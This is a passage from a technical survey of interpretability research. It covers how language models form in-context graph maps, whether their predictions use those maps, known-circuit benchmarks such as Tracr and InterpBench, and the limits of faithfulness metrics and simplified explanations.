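Mixing may also explain why the usual order of the days remained more prominent than the scrambled ring in the days-of-the-week test. Mixing adds information from each day's new neighbours to the day's original vector without replacing it, so a strong existing pattern can remain stronger than the new one.

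Single activations in Llama also show traces of mixing. When Arditi plotted each of the last 200 positions of a walk separately, the points for *math* after *plane* or *egg* tended to lie between the average for *math* and the average for the preceding word.

Arditi notes several limitations. A real attention head passes the previous word's vector through a matrix that discards most of its dimensions, rather than adding it unchanged. The calculation also includes only one round of mixing, while Llama has many heads and layers, with MLPs in between. The experiments cover only the 4 × 4 grid, where copying is enough. And previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so mixing alone does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words.

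### Why the map appears late

Sample size is unlikely to explain the delay. Park and colleagues average over the last 50 tokens at every stage of a long walk, so later plots do not use more data than earlier ones. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a theory in which the activations converge both along the prompt and through the layers.

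Within a layer, the vectors for different occurrences of a word x approach a single vector z(x), which depends only on the word. At position k in the prompt, the error is at most proportional to 1/√k, so a prompt four times as long halves this bound. One reason is that early in a walk, some words have been visited much more often than others, and these counts even out slowly.

From one layer to the next, each word's vector moves towards those of its neighbours:

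*new z(x) = a · z(x) + b · (average of z over the neighbours of x) + c*

The weights a and b can differ between layers. The term c is the same for every word, so it does not affect the shape of the map. Repeated averaging gradually removes patterns that change sharply between neighbours and leaves the smoother ones, which follow the overall shape of the graph. In the six-word ring, a second round of averaging raises the share of variance in the first two components from 90% to 99%.

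The theory explains why the energy falls but never reaches zero. When Yang and colleagues split Llama's energy into separate patterns, the total fell from layer to layer while the two most gradual patterns grew. The theory also explains why the grid is distorted, with its edges narrower than its middle. Attention favours words that occur often, and a walk visits the inner words more often than the outer ones.

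Yang and colleagues also predicted that the model would tolerate errors in the walk. They made 1% of the steps jump to a random word, and after enough context, Llama's predictions followed only valid edges. A model that only copied each word's most frequent successors would also ignore rare errors, so this result does not support the theory over copying.

The theory assumes the attention patterns rather than deriving them. Over 72% of Llama's attention weight goes to earlier occurrences of the same word, to neighbouring words, or to the first token of the prompt. But the first token receives attention regardless of the graph, and Yang and colleagues do not report how much weight goes to neighbours alone.

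The theory is also hard to reconcile with Arditi's results. It assumes that attention spreads over all earlier occurrences of neighbouring words, a generalized form of what induction heads do, but the grid remained after the 32 strongest induction heads were removed. The grid does seem to need a previous-token head, which puts most of its weight on a single neighbour. In Arditi's plot, occurrences of the same word still formed separate clusters according to the preceding word after more than 1,200 tokens, although the theory predicts that they would be close to a common point by then. Repeated averaging remains a plausible reason for the delay, but the 1/√k bound does not predict when the map should appear.

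### Whether predictions depend on the map

Even if the map is a by-product of mixing, later layers could use it. Park and colleagues replaced the first two principal components of the last word's representation with those of another word, to try to move the model to that word's place on the map. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the edit. Replacing three components raised this to 68%. They conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions.

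The same components also help identify the current word, so after the edit, an induction circuit might simply look up the other word's successors, and the prediction would change in the same way.

Jack Ransome (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, 2026) removed the map instead of editing it. He first compared the directions that contain the map across repeated walks. They were similar when words kept their places, but barely related when words traded places. Neighbour mixing would produce this pattern because it changes a word's vector when its neighbours change.

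Ransome then kept the words in place, found three directions that captured most of the map in ten walks, and removed them from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. The predictions therefore depend on something in the map's directions. But the control is weak, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1% of the variation on average. A fairer comparison would remove three directions that separate the sixteen words equally well but do not reflect their places on the grid.

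Ransome also removed these directions and attention heads together. With the top two heads, the losses from the two removals roughly added up. Removing 32 heads alone left an accuracy of 28%, and removing the map as well left 20%, close to chance. Each removal lowered accuracy even after the other, which suggests that the heads also affect predictions by routes other than the map, and that the map does not come only from these heads. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how the heads contribute, but not all of it.

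Ransome wrongly writes that removing the induction heads in Arditi's experiment destroyed both accuracy and the grid. Arditi destroyed the grid by removing the previous-token heads. This mistake hides Arditi's most useful result, that the grid can survive when the predictions are poor. The "copy heads" in Ransome's own experiment are probably previous-token heads as well, since his 28% is closer to the 0.30 that Arditi reports for those heads than to the 0.40 for induction heads.

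### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate copying from inference with a prompt that combines two graphs. Each 100-token segment comes from a walk on either a 4 × 4 grid or a ring of sixteen words. They conclude from learning curves, activation geometry and interventions that induction circuits and inferred structure work in parallel in Llama-3.1-8B.

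The learning curves use a formula adapted from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. It treats the examples in a prompt as evidence that gradually overcomes an initial bias:

*probability of the new behaviour = σ(b + γ · N^(1 − α) + a · m)*

Here σ converts any number into a probability, b is the initial bias, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of any steering vector. The constant γ scales the effect of the examples, a scales the effect of steering, and α makes later examples count for less. With b = −4, γ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and no steering, the probability is 0.12 after 100 examples, 0.50 after 400 and 0.88 after 900.

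Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on questions about personas, such as a psychopathic one, and on sentiment labels with swapped meanings. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's behaviour on held-out data. Bigelow and colleagues did not test graph walks or induction circuits. Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe the Bigelow paper as evidence for both Bayesian updating and induction circuits, but the "dual nature" in its title refers to prompting and steering. The formula could describe the slow start and later rise that Park and colleagues saw, but a copying circuit that strengthens with repetition could produce the same curve.

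Kowalyshyn and colleagues add a penalty for complex graphs. They count 96 bits to list the grid's 24 edges and 64 bits to list the ring's 16. In their fits, Llama needs more context to learn the grid, which they consider inconsistent with induction heads. But copying would also be slower on the grid, because the same number of words is spread over more possible steps. A walk of 480 steps crosses each edge of the ring about 15 times in each direction, compared with about 10 times for the grid. They also find that Llama learns the grid later when more of the prompt comes from the ring. Copying would also cause this delay, because the prompt would contain fewer steps on the grid.

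Kowalyshyn and colleagues' measurements of geometry do not show the expected trend, although they write that the geometry and the behaviour change together. They divide the energy by the overall spread of the activations, so a better map should have a lower value. On the ring, this value is 0.785 in a short prompt and 0.828 ± 0.076 after 1,400 tokens. Unrelated random vectors would score about 1.07 on this ring, so the activations probably contain some ring structure, but the measurements do not show that structure growing with context.

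When both graphs used the same sixteen words in equal proportion, PCA showed the grid and the ring in orthogonal directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that an induction circuit would have produced a single blended map, but they did not test this.

Neighbour mixing can produce two separate maps. Suppose sixteen words are numbered from 0 to 15 and placed on two rings. One ring links numbers that differ by 1, and the other links numbers that differ by 5, both wrapping round after 15. The words' vectors start at right angles to each other, as before, and mixing adds to each the average of its four neighbours. PCA then shows one ring in the first two components and the other in the third and fourth. A grid and a ring would need their own calculation, but this example shows that two orthogonal maps do not rule out mixing.

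The interventions are the strongest part of the study. Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired grid and ring prompts that ended on the same word and patched the activation at the last position from the grid run into the ring run. They then measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. The shift was 60% of the full difference at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. This shows that the activation contains the information that determines the prediction, but near the end of a 32-layer network, that information is largely the prediction itself.

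To rule out copying, they looked separately at "held-out" edges, grid edges that never appeared in the ring prompt. Patching also favoured neighbours along these edges in the late layers. But the patched activation came from the grid run, where a 1,400-word walk crosses each edge about 29 times in each direction. An induction circuit could therefore have written the answer into the activation before the patch. A proper test would need edges that appear in neither prompt.

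Steering is less prone to this problem because it uses an average over many prompts. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts, then added five times the difference to the activations for new ring prompts. This produced 45% of the full shift, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and about zero for a vector made with shuffled labels. Llama therefore seems to have a general signal for which graph a prompt comes from. The experiment does not show how the model computes this signal, and steering had much less effect on held-out edges.

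### What is settled about graph tracing

Researchers have reproduced the maps in several models and on several graphs, so their existence is not in doubt. Llama relies heavily on induction and previous-token heads to trace the 4 × 4 grid, and the map alone cannot keep accuracy high without the induction heads. The PCA plots and the drop in energy are poor evidence that the model has inferred a graph, because neighbour mixing produces both.

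It is unclear whether the model uses the arrangement of words on the map. Park and colleagues' edit and Ransome's ablation show that predictions depend on the directions in which the map lies, but those directions also contain information about the current word. Mixing is a good explanation for the basic shape, though nobody has shown in detail how Llama's heads and layers produce it, or why it takes so long to appear.

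A model that predicts valid neighbours after a long walk may not be using its map, because it can succeed by copying earlier steps. Better evidence would come from testing it on valid steps that never appear in the walk, or on tasks that copying cannot solve. Lepori and colleagues tried one such task, completing pairs of words that lie two steps apart, and found that models mostly fail to use their maps.

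## Whether language models can use a graph they have represented

Lepori and colleagues reported in early 2026 that language models mostly fail to answer questions about a graph when copying is not enough. In September 2026, another group got better answers by changing only the prompt, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the map.

### Why a map may be inert

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert if it doesn't. A map can therefore be deployable inside the walk and inert in a question that follows. To be flexibly deployable, it must also play a causal role in the model's answer to that question. Ransome's ablation suggests that predictions inside the walk depend at least partly on the map's directions, but it doesn't show whether answers to later questions do.

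Take the "two steps down" question from the nine-word grid, where *apple* goes with *car*, *bird* goes with *egg*, and *sand* should go with *plane*. When *sand* appears in the question, its vector starts with only the word's ordinary meaning. To use the map, the model has to:

1. fetch each word's place on the grid from its earlier occurrences in the walk;
2. work out the rule from the two examples;
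3. find the word two places below *sand*.

Each step needs the result of the previous one, so it has to happen in a later layer. If the map becomes clear only late in the network, few layers remain for the steps that use it. Lepori and colleagues speculate that making the map available to earlier layers could partly solve the problem, but they did not test this.

### The same walk in a message and in a reply

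The first experiment uses three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model, with grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For a line, the prompt lists random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. The words appear either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. When they appear in the reply, the model continues the sequence directly. When they appear in the user's message, several formatting tokens separate the last word from the point where the model has to name a valid next word.

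The models did this reliably when the walk was in the reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message. The map was about as good in the user's message as in the reply, and if anything slightly better. Longer prompts did not help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models mostly cannot use the map after even a short delay.

Copying could also explain the result. An induction head searches for earlier occurrences of the current token. At the end of the walk, the current token is the word whose neighbour the model needs, but after the formatting tokens it no longer is. The delay would therefore disrupt copying too, and the model may not have used the map in either case.

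### Applying a rule to the hidden grid

The second experiment, called adaptive world modeling, uses questions like the one about *sand*. The rules are one step down, two steps down and, on the 5 × 5 grid, two steps down and one across. Most prompts include ten example pairs. The 4 × 4 grid has only eight two-step pairs, so its two-step prompts include six.

The open models reached about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid with both the one-step and two-step rules. This is less impressive than it sounds. For the one-step rule, a model can guess any word that appeared next to the query word in the walk. Twelve words on the grid have another word below them: two of these have two neighbours, six have three and four have four. The expected score from guessing is:

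*(2 × ½ + 6 × ⅓ + 4 × ¼) / 12 = 33%*

On a line of 16 words, the same strategy scores 53%.

Guessing a neighbour does not work for the two-step rule, but a model can still improve its odds by elimination. The six examples contain twelve different words, and the query is a thirteenth. None of these thirteen can be the answer, so a model that picks one of the three remaining words is right a third of the time. A score of 40% is only slightly above either guessing baseline.

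Some models scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main problem. Lepori and colleagues also found that the map was less clear in the activations for the example pairs than in those for the walk. Neighbour mixing would explain this, because the token before a word in an example pair is no longer its neighbour on the grid. The map may not have carried over to the example pairs, where the model needed it.

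### Reasoning models

A model that writes out intermediate steps could reconstruct the graph in words. Lepori and colleagues tested four such models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lines are probably easier because a model can rebuild one by joining pairs end to end.

Most of the four models could still predict valid next words on grids. The two Gemini models also had near-perfect scores when the prompt described the grid explicitly, so they could infer the rule. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size. The grading was lenient, since an answer counted even if it put the words in the wrong places. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples linked positions on it, improved their answers but did not make them perfect.

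Limiting written reasoning to 128 tokens generally worsened Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance, but switching it off sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash much more accurate.

### Demonstrations from other worlds

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) adds up to 32 solved problems to the prompt before the final question. Each has its own walk, example pairs and answer. Each problem also assigns fruit names to the graph afresh, so the model cannot reuse an earlier answer. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar with three rounds on the same 5 × 5 grid, with the words in the same places, and performance stayed poor.

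The new demonstrations raised accuracy on two-step questions in all nine models tested. These were six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, and GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, although it had to answer without written reasoning. In the Qwen3 models, demonstrations helped even when they came from graphs of a different shape.

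Part of the gain comes from elimination. With more demonstrations, models more often chose one of the three words that had not yet appeared in a pair. To see how much the graph mattered, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about which words are neighbours. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk, so most of their improvement did not require the graph. The closed models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk. They were also right much more than a third of the time when they chose one of the three remaining words. Their results are the best evidence that demonstrations help a model use the graph, but researchers cannot examine these models' internals.

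### A map in a different place

In the open models, Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that places each word on a plane so that neighbours lie close together. Its score is the chance that a random pair of neighbours lies closer together than a random pair of non-neighbours, so guessing gives 0.5. In layer 20 of the smallest Qwen3 model, the score on the 4 × 4 grid was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The energy, which measures how close neighbours are in the activations, also hardly changed.

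The demonstrations therefore did not improve the map, but the map was not very good to begin with. The walks had only 48 to 80 words, far fewer than in most earlier experiments. A 64-step walk crosses each of the grid's 24 edges 2.7 times on average, so listing the pairs of consecutive words would reveal most of the edges. This is a much higher baseline than the random vectors that Matsutani and colleagues used for comparison.

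The map's location did change. Matsutani and colleagues measured the overlap between the probe's planes, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

| Comparison | Layer 4 | Layer 20 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations and 16 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 16 demonstrations and 32 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The first few demonstrations thus shift the map considerably in the later layers, and further demonstrations shift it little. On last-layer activations from prompts with 16 demonstrations, a probe trained on activations from prompts without demonstrations still scored 0.66, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on the 16-demonstration activations.

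Matsutani and colleagues also report that the average activation shifts almost perpendicularly to the map. This is weaker evidence of relocation than the low overlap, which shows that the plane itself has turned. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a given plane. Such a shift also leaves the distances between words unchanged.

### Erasing the map

To test whether predictions depend on the map, Matsutani and colleagues removed it from the activations for the final walk:

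*new h = h − P(h − average h)*

Here h is the activation for a word, and P keeps only the part that lies in the map's plane. The edit gives every word the same position on the map. After 20 rounds of applying the edit at every layer and training a new probe on what was left, the probe in layer 20 still scored about 0.70, so much of the information survived.

The control removes random directions perpendicular to the map, scaled so that each word's activation changes by the same amount. This is stricter than Ransome's control, whose random directions contained almost none of the variation. The table shows how much each edit lowered the log probability of the correct answer on the 4 × 4 grid. A value of 0.10 means the probability fell by about 10%.

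| Model | Map, no demonstrations | Random, no demonstrations | Map, 16 demonstrations | Random, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Matsutani and colleagues compare erasing the map with making a random edit. Without demonstrations, erasing the map in Qwen3-4B did 0.104 less harm than the random edit, but with 16 demonstrations it did 0.054 more. The difference moved in the same direction for all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the change was statistically significant for 12. They conclude that demonstrations make models use the map more.

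The separate figures for the two edits weaken this conclusion. With demonstrations, the random edit did less harm in all 15 cases, but erasing the map did more harm in only eight of them. The demonstrations may mainly have made the models less sensitive to disturbances in the walk, for example because elimination does not require the walk. The best evidence for the conclusion comes from Qwen3-14B, where erasing the map did more harm with demonstrations on all five graphs, though sometimes only slightly.

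Two other measurements, both correlational, are consistent with greater use of the walk. With demonstrations, the words in the example pairs matched the graph more closely, a match that Lepori and colleagues had found lacking. The position that produces the answer also attended more to the walk relative to the example pairs.

### Puzzles, web pages and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues then tried demonstrations from other worlds on four more practical benchmarks, and scores rose on all of them. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are collections of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. In Mind2Web, the model has to choose the next action on a web page, and the demonstrations came from other websites. In the Othello task, a pretrained language model sees a list of moves and has to produce a legal one.

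These results show that the prompting method is useful, but not that it works by making a map available. Matsutani and colleagues did not look for a representation of the board inside the models or erase one. They scored ARC puzzles by the share of correct cells because the models rarely solved one completely, and copying the input grid already gets 51% of cells right on ARC-AGI-1 and 57% on ARC-AGI-2. In Othello, a randomly chosen empty square is a legal move 41% of the time, compared with 16% for a square chosen from the whole board, so a model could improve a great deal just by learning to avoid occupied squares.

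### More passes through the same layers

If the map forms too late in the network, running the same layers again might help. A looped transformer applies a block of layers several times, so the block can work on its own earlier results. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), small looped models learned to follow a chain of links for several steps, while an ordinary four-layer model with about as many weights managed at most one. One looped model answered four-step questions with 96% accuracy even though probes could barely decode the second and third steps, so a failed probe does not show that a model has skipped a step.

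Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tested looped language models of up to about 2.5 billion weights on graph tracing. They also tested "grown" models, which start with four layers and gain more by duplicating existing ones during training. In the largest models, removing induction heads generally hurt the ability to learn from examples more in looped and grown models than in an ordinary one. Better graph tracing in such models could therefore come from better copying. Kapl and colleagues tested only next-word prediction within the walk, so it remains open whether looping helps a model use its map to answer a new question.

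### Forming the map or reading it out

For the open models that Lepori and colleagues tested, the evidence suggests that the main difficulty is reading out the map. The map was equally good whether or not the model could name the next word, and some models could apply the rules once they had coordinates. The reasoning models had trouble earlier, because they did not always recognize the grid. "Reading out" may also be a misleading description if the map is only a by-product of neighbour mixing, because the model may never have learned to read such a pattern.

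The later study shows that the right prompt can overcome much of the failure, at least in the strongest models. It does not establish that moving the map causes the improvement. To test this, researchers could move the map in the same way without demonstrations and see whether accuracy rises. They would need an open model that clearly does better than elimination, and the Qwen3 models barely did.

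## Testing interpretability methods on models with a known mechanism

If erasing a map from Qwen3 has little effect, the model may not use the map, or the method may have failed to erase it. Researchers can't check which explanation is right, because nobody knows how Qwen3 works. They therefore also test their methods on transformers that they built with a known mechanism.

### Compiling a program into weights

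*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. An instruction that treats each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In plain words, the program is:

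```
is_x     = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0
fraction = average of is_x up to and including this position
```

The compiled model has two layers. On the input *x a c x*, it works like this:

1. The residual stream starts out with each token and its position.
2. In layer 1, attention does nothing. The MLP checks each token and writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into a dimension reserved for *is_x*.
3. In layer 2, the attention head spreads its weight evenly over the current and earlier positions and averages *is_x*. It writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into a dimension reserved for *fraction*. At the last position, for example, the average is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1/2.
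4. The MLP in layer 2 does nothing, and the model outputs the fractions.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, all labeled by the compiler. Most of the model's weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own direction. Trained models tend to pack many features into overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. A method that relies on sparse values or separate directions could therefore succeed on a compiled model and fail on a trained one.

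Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream with gradient descent. The counting model still worked with six dimensions. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. The original used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number. Compression had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described the model exactly.

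### Training a model around a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train a new transformer to imitate a compiled one component by component. They assign each component of the compiled model to a component of the new one, then use patching during training.

Suppose the new model is processing *x a c x*, and the researchers patch in the output of its layer 1 MLP from a run on *x x a x*. If this MLP computes *is_x*, the values are now 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last fraction should be 3/4. Training adjusts the weights until the new model outputs 3/4.

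This still allows components outside the intended circuit to affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore patched those components too, and penalized the model if its output changed. They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both kinds of test every time on validation data.

The full collection has 86 models. Most come from small programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, and one is based on a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 for indirect object identification. In this task, a model must continue "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Ann". The models' weights resemble those of ordinary trained models much more than compiled weights do. But each model performs only one small task, and such models are hard to make. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more programs, 21 of the resulting models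 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and only eight were usable.

The advantage of a known circuit is that researchers can count the connections a method misses or wrongly includes. In other models they have to rely on faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when they replace the signals from everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as:

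*faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)*

Each term is the strength of the preference for one answer over another, and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 3 with only the circuit and 0 in the empty model, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

Gupta and colleagues used their known circuits to compare several search methods. ACDC tests connections by patching and discards those that make little difference. It clearly did better than Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask to select components. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference between them. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching, did poorly, but a refined version, EAP-IG, did about as well as ACDC.

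### What a failure on a known circuit means

Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method cannot find the circuit in such a small model, it will not give faithful results in a large one. Success is weaker evidence because it shows only that the method can work on a small model with one task. Lindner and colleagues likewise call tests on compiled models a minimum bar.

This asymmetry is reasonable, but a method can also fail because of a flaw in the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had unusually small gradients, possibly because of the strict training. The small gradients could explain why EAP and Subnetwork Probing, which both rely on gradients, did badly. Before rejecting a method, researchers should check that it failed for a reason that also applies to ordinary models.

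Strict training may also make the search too easy. It suppresses any influence from outside the circuit, so it probably removes the backup components that can take over in ordinary models when researchers ablate the main ones.

Known circuits are also useful for testing how well AI agents do interpretability research, because an agent cannot simply recall a published analysis. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave agents 84 InterpBench circuits and asked them to explain each component. The best agent chose the correct role from five options for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The stronger agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but often made mistakes when testing them.

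### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Automated searches usually try to find a small circuit with high faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They used ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in pretrained language models, mostly GPT-2 small, for which researchers had worked out circuits by hand.

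They measured each circuit's faithfulness (how close its output probabilities were to the intact model's on 100 prompts) and its agreement (how often it gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts). In one task, they counted acceptable answers instead of matching ones. A pair of circuits is misranked if the more faithful circuit has lower agreement.

In the first experiment, which involved no search, Geng and colleagues replaced between one component and 75% of the components in each known or published circuit with others from outside it, using 30 random seeds for each size of change. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4% to 8% of pairs in the pretrained models and 1% to 16% in InterpBench.

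They then ran four search methods with 30 seeds on each of the 14 tasks, for 1,680 runs. Edge-SP is a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects connections. The table shows the share of misranked pairs among circuits found by the same method.

| Search method | Pretrained, signals from other prompts | Pretrained, zeros | InterpBench, signals from other prompts | InterpBench, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
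| EAP | 15.9% | 44.1% | 7.2% | 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 37.6% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 39.9% | 8.4% | 51.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 42.9% | 16.2% | 38.9% |

The most striking failures also came from replacing signals with zeros. On one InterpBench task, faithfulness misranked 72% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher had agreement 61 percentage points lower on average. But Gupta and colleagues trained these models to withstand patching, not zeroing, and had already found that zeroing components outside the circuit affects the output. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the average gap in agreement for misranked comparisons of this kind was at most 0.34 points on any InterpBench task.

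Many of the other errors were small too. In the first experiment, with signals from other prompts, the median loss was one point in the pretrained models and half a point in InterpBench. One point is one prompt in a hundred, so some misrankings may be due to chance differences between the two sets of prompts. However, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings in the pretrained models led to a loss of at least five points, which is harder to explain by chance.

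High agreement also doesn't show that a circuit is the true one. On the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits averaged 99.7% to 100% agreement, while the known circuits reached 97.3% to 100%. Nearly every run of EAP-IG found a different circuit, so almost none can match the known one exactly. The circuits may still share the important connections, because Geng and colleagues' versions of the known circuits contain many extra connections. In the largest, 30 connections from the original graph became 587.

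Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, and a worse circuit may happen to perform better with the new inputs. To test this, they restored some of the original signals for 100 misranked pairs without changing the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

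This is good evidence that the replaced signals matter, but the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the figure of 96 does not mean that a typical restoration works. A restored signal can also supply information that the circuit could not compute. A useful comparison would be how often the same restorations overturn correct rankings.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

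A simplified account of a model can be accurate on familiar inputs and wrong on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. After `( [ ] { }`, for example, only the first bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first layer appears to work out the nesting depth at each position. The second uses the depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The models were almost perfect on new bracket structures and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

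Researchers often try to understand an attention head by looking only at the directions in which its queries and keys vary most. Friedman and colleagues put a head simplified in this way back into the model. When the head kept only four dimensions, the model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures, but often different ones on new structures. With eight dimensions, it failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

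The main directions capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These features are often enough for familiar sequences, but new sequences may require finer distinctions that account for little of the variation.

A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend only to its best match, the simplified model behaved like the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

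The same problem appeared in a weaker form in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but did about as well on more deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java. The gap was largest for words that had already occurred. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and 61% in the new languages. Copying a word requires attention to exactly the right place, whereas local context is often enough to predict a space or a keyword.

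*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a related problem with sparse autoencoders: a change in the input, such as a switch of language, can make a model use directions that the autoencoder's features do not cover well.

### Many explanations for one network

Even on familiar inputs, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including:

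- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

One common approach is to find a circuit that reproduces the output and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the output perfectly. On average, each allowed about 536 ways of assigning logical steps to its neurons.

Another approach is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under patching. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each, so the patching test could not determine which algorithm the network used. InterpBench relies on the same kind of test, so even there, the original program may not be the only description that fits.

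As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, so these results do not predict how many explanations would fit one.

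XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Stricter tests can rule out more explanations. Suppose two parallel pathways can each produce the answer. A circuit with either one passes the usual test, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that also intervening on single components leaves only one explanation in that case. Méloux and colleagues add that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. It does matter for the dispute over how language models trace graphs.

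Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar ambiguity in small pretrained language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of selected groups of 12 neurons. In one case, patching in activations from a simpler question about the main character changed the answer to a question about *The Lion King* from "Scar", which was correct, to "Simba". In Qwen3-1.7B, patching four of the 12 neurons was enough to do this. Across three models, patching the full group changed the preferred answer to 28 questions. For 17 of them, there were two subsets with no neurons in common, either of which was enough to change the answer.

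Yavuz also showed how a standard control, zeroing random neurons for comparison, can mislead researchers into thinking that selected neurons store facts. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero weakened the preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. However, replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

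## Addition in small transformers and in large language models

Addition allows an unusually close comparison between small models trained on the task and pretrained language models. Researchers have worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Several groups have since looked for the same mechanism in Llama and similar models, which learned to add from ordinary text.

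### Numbers as angles

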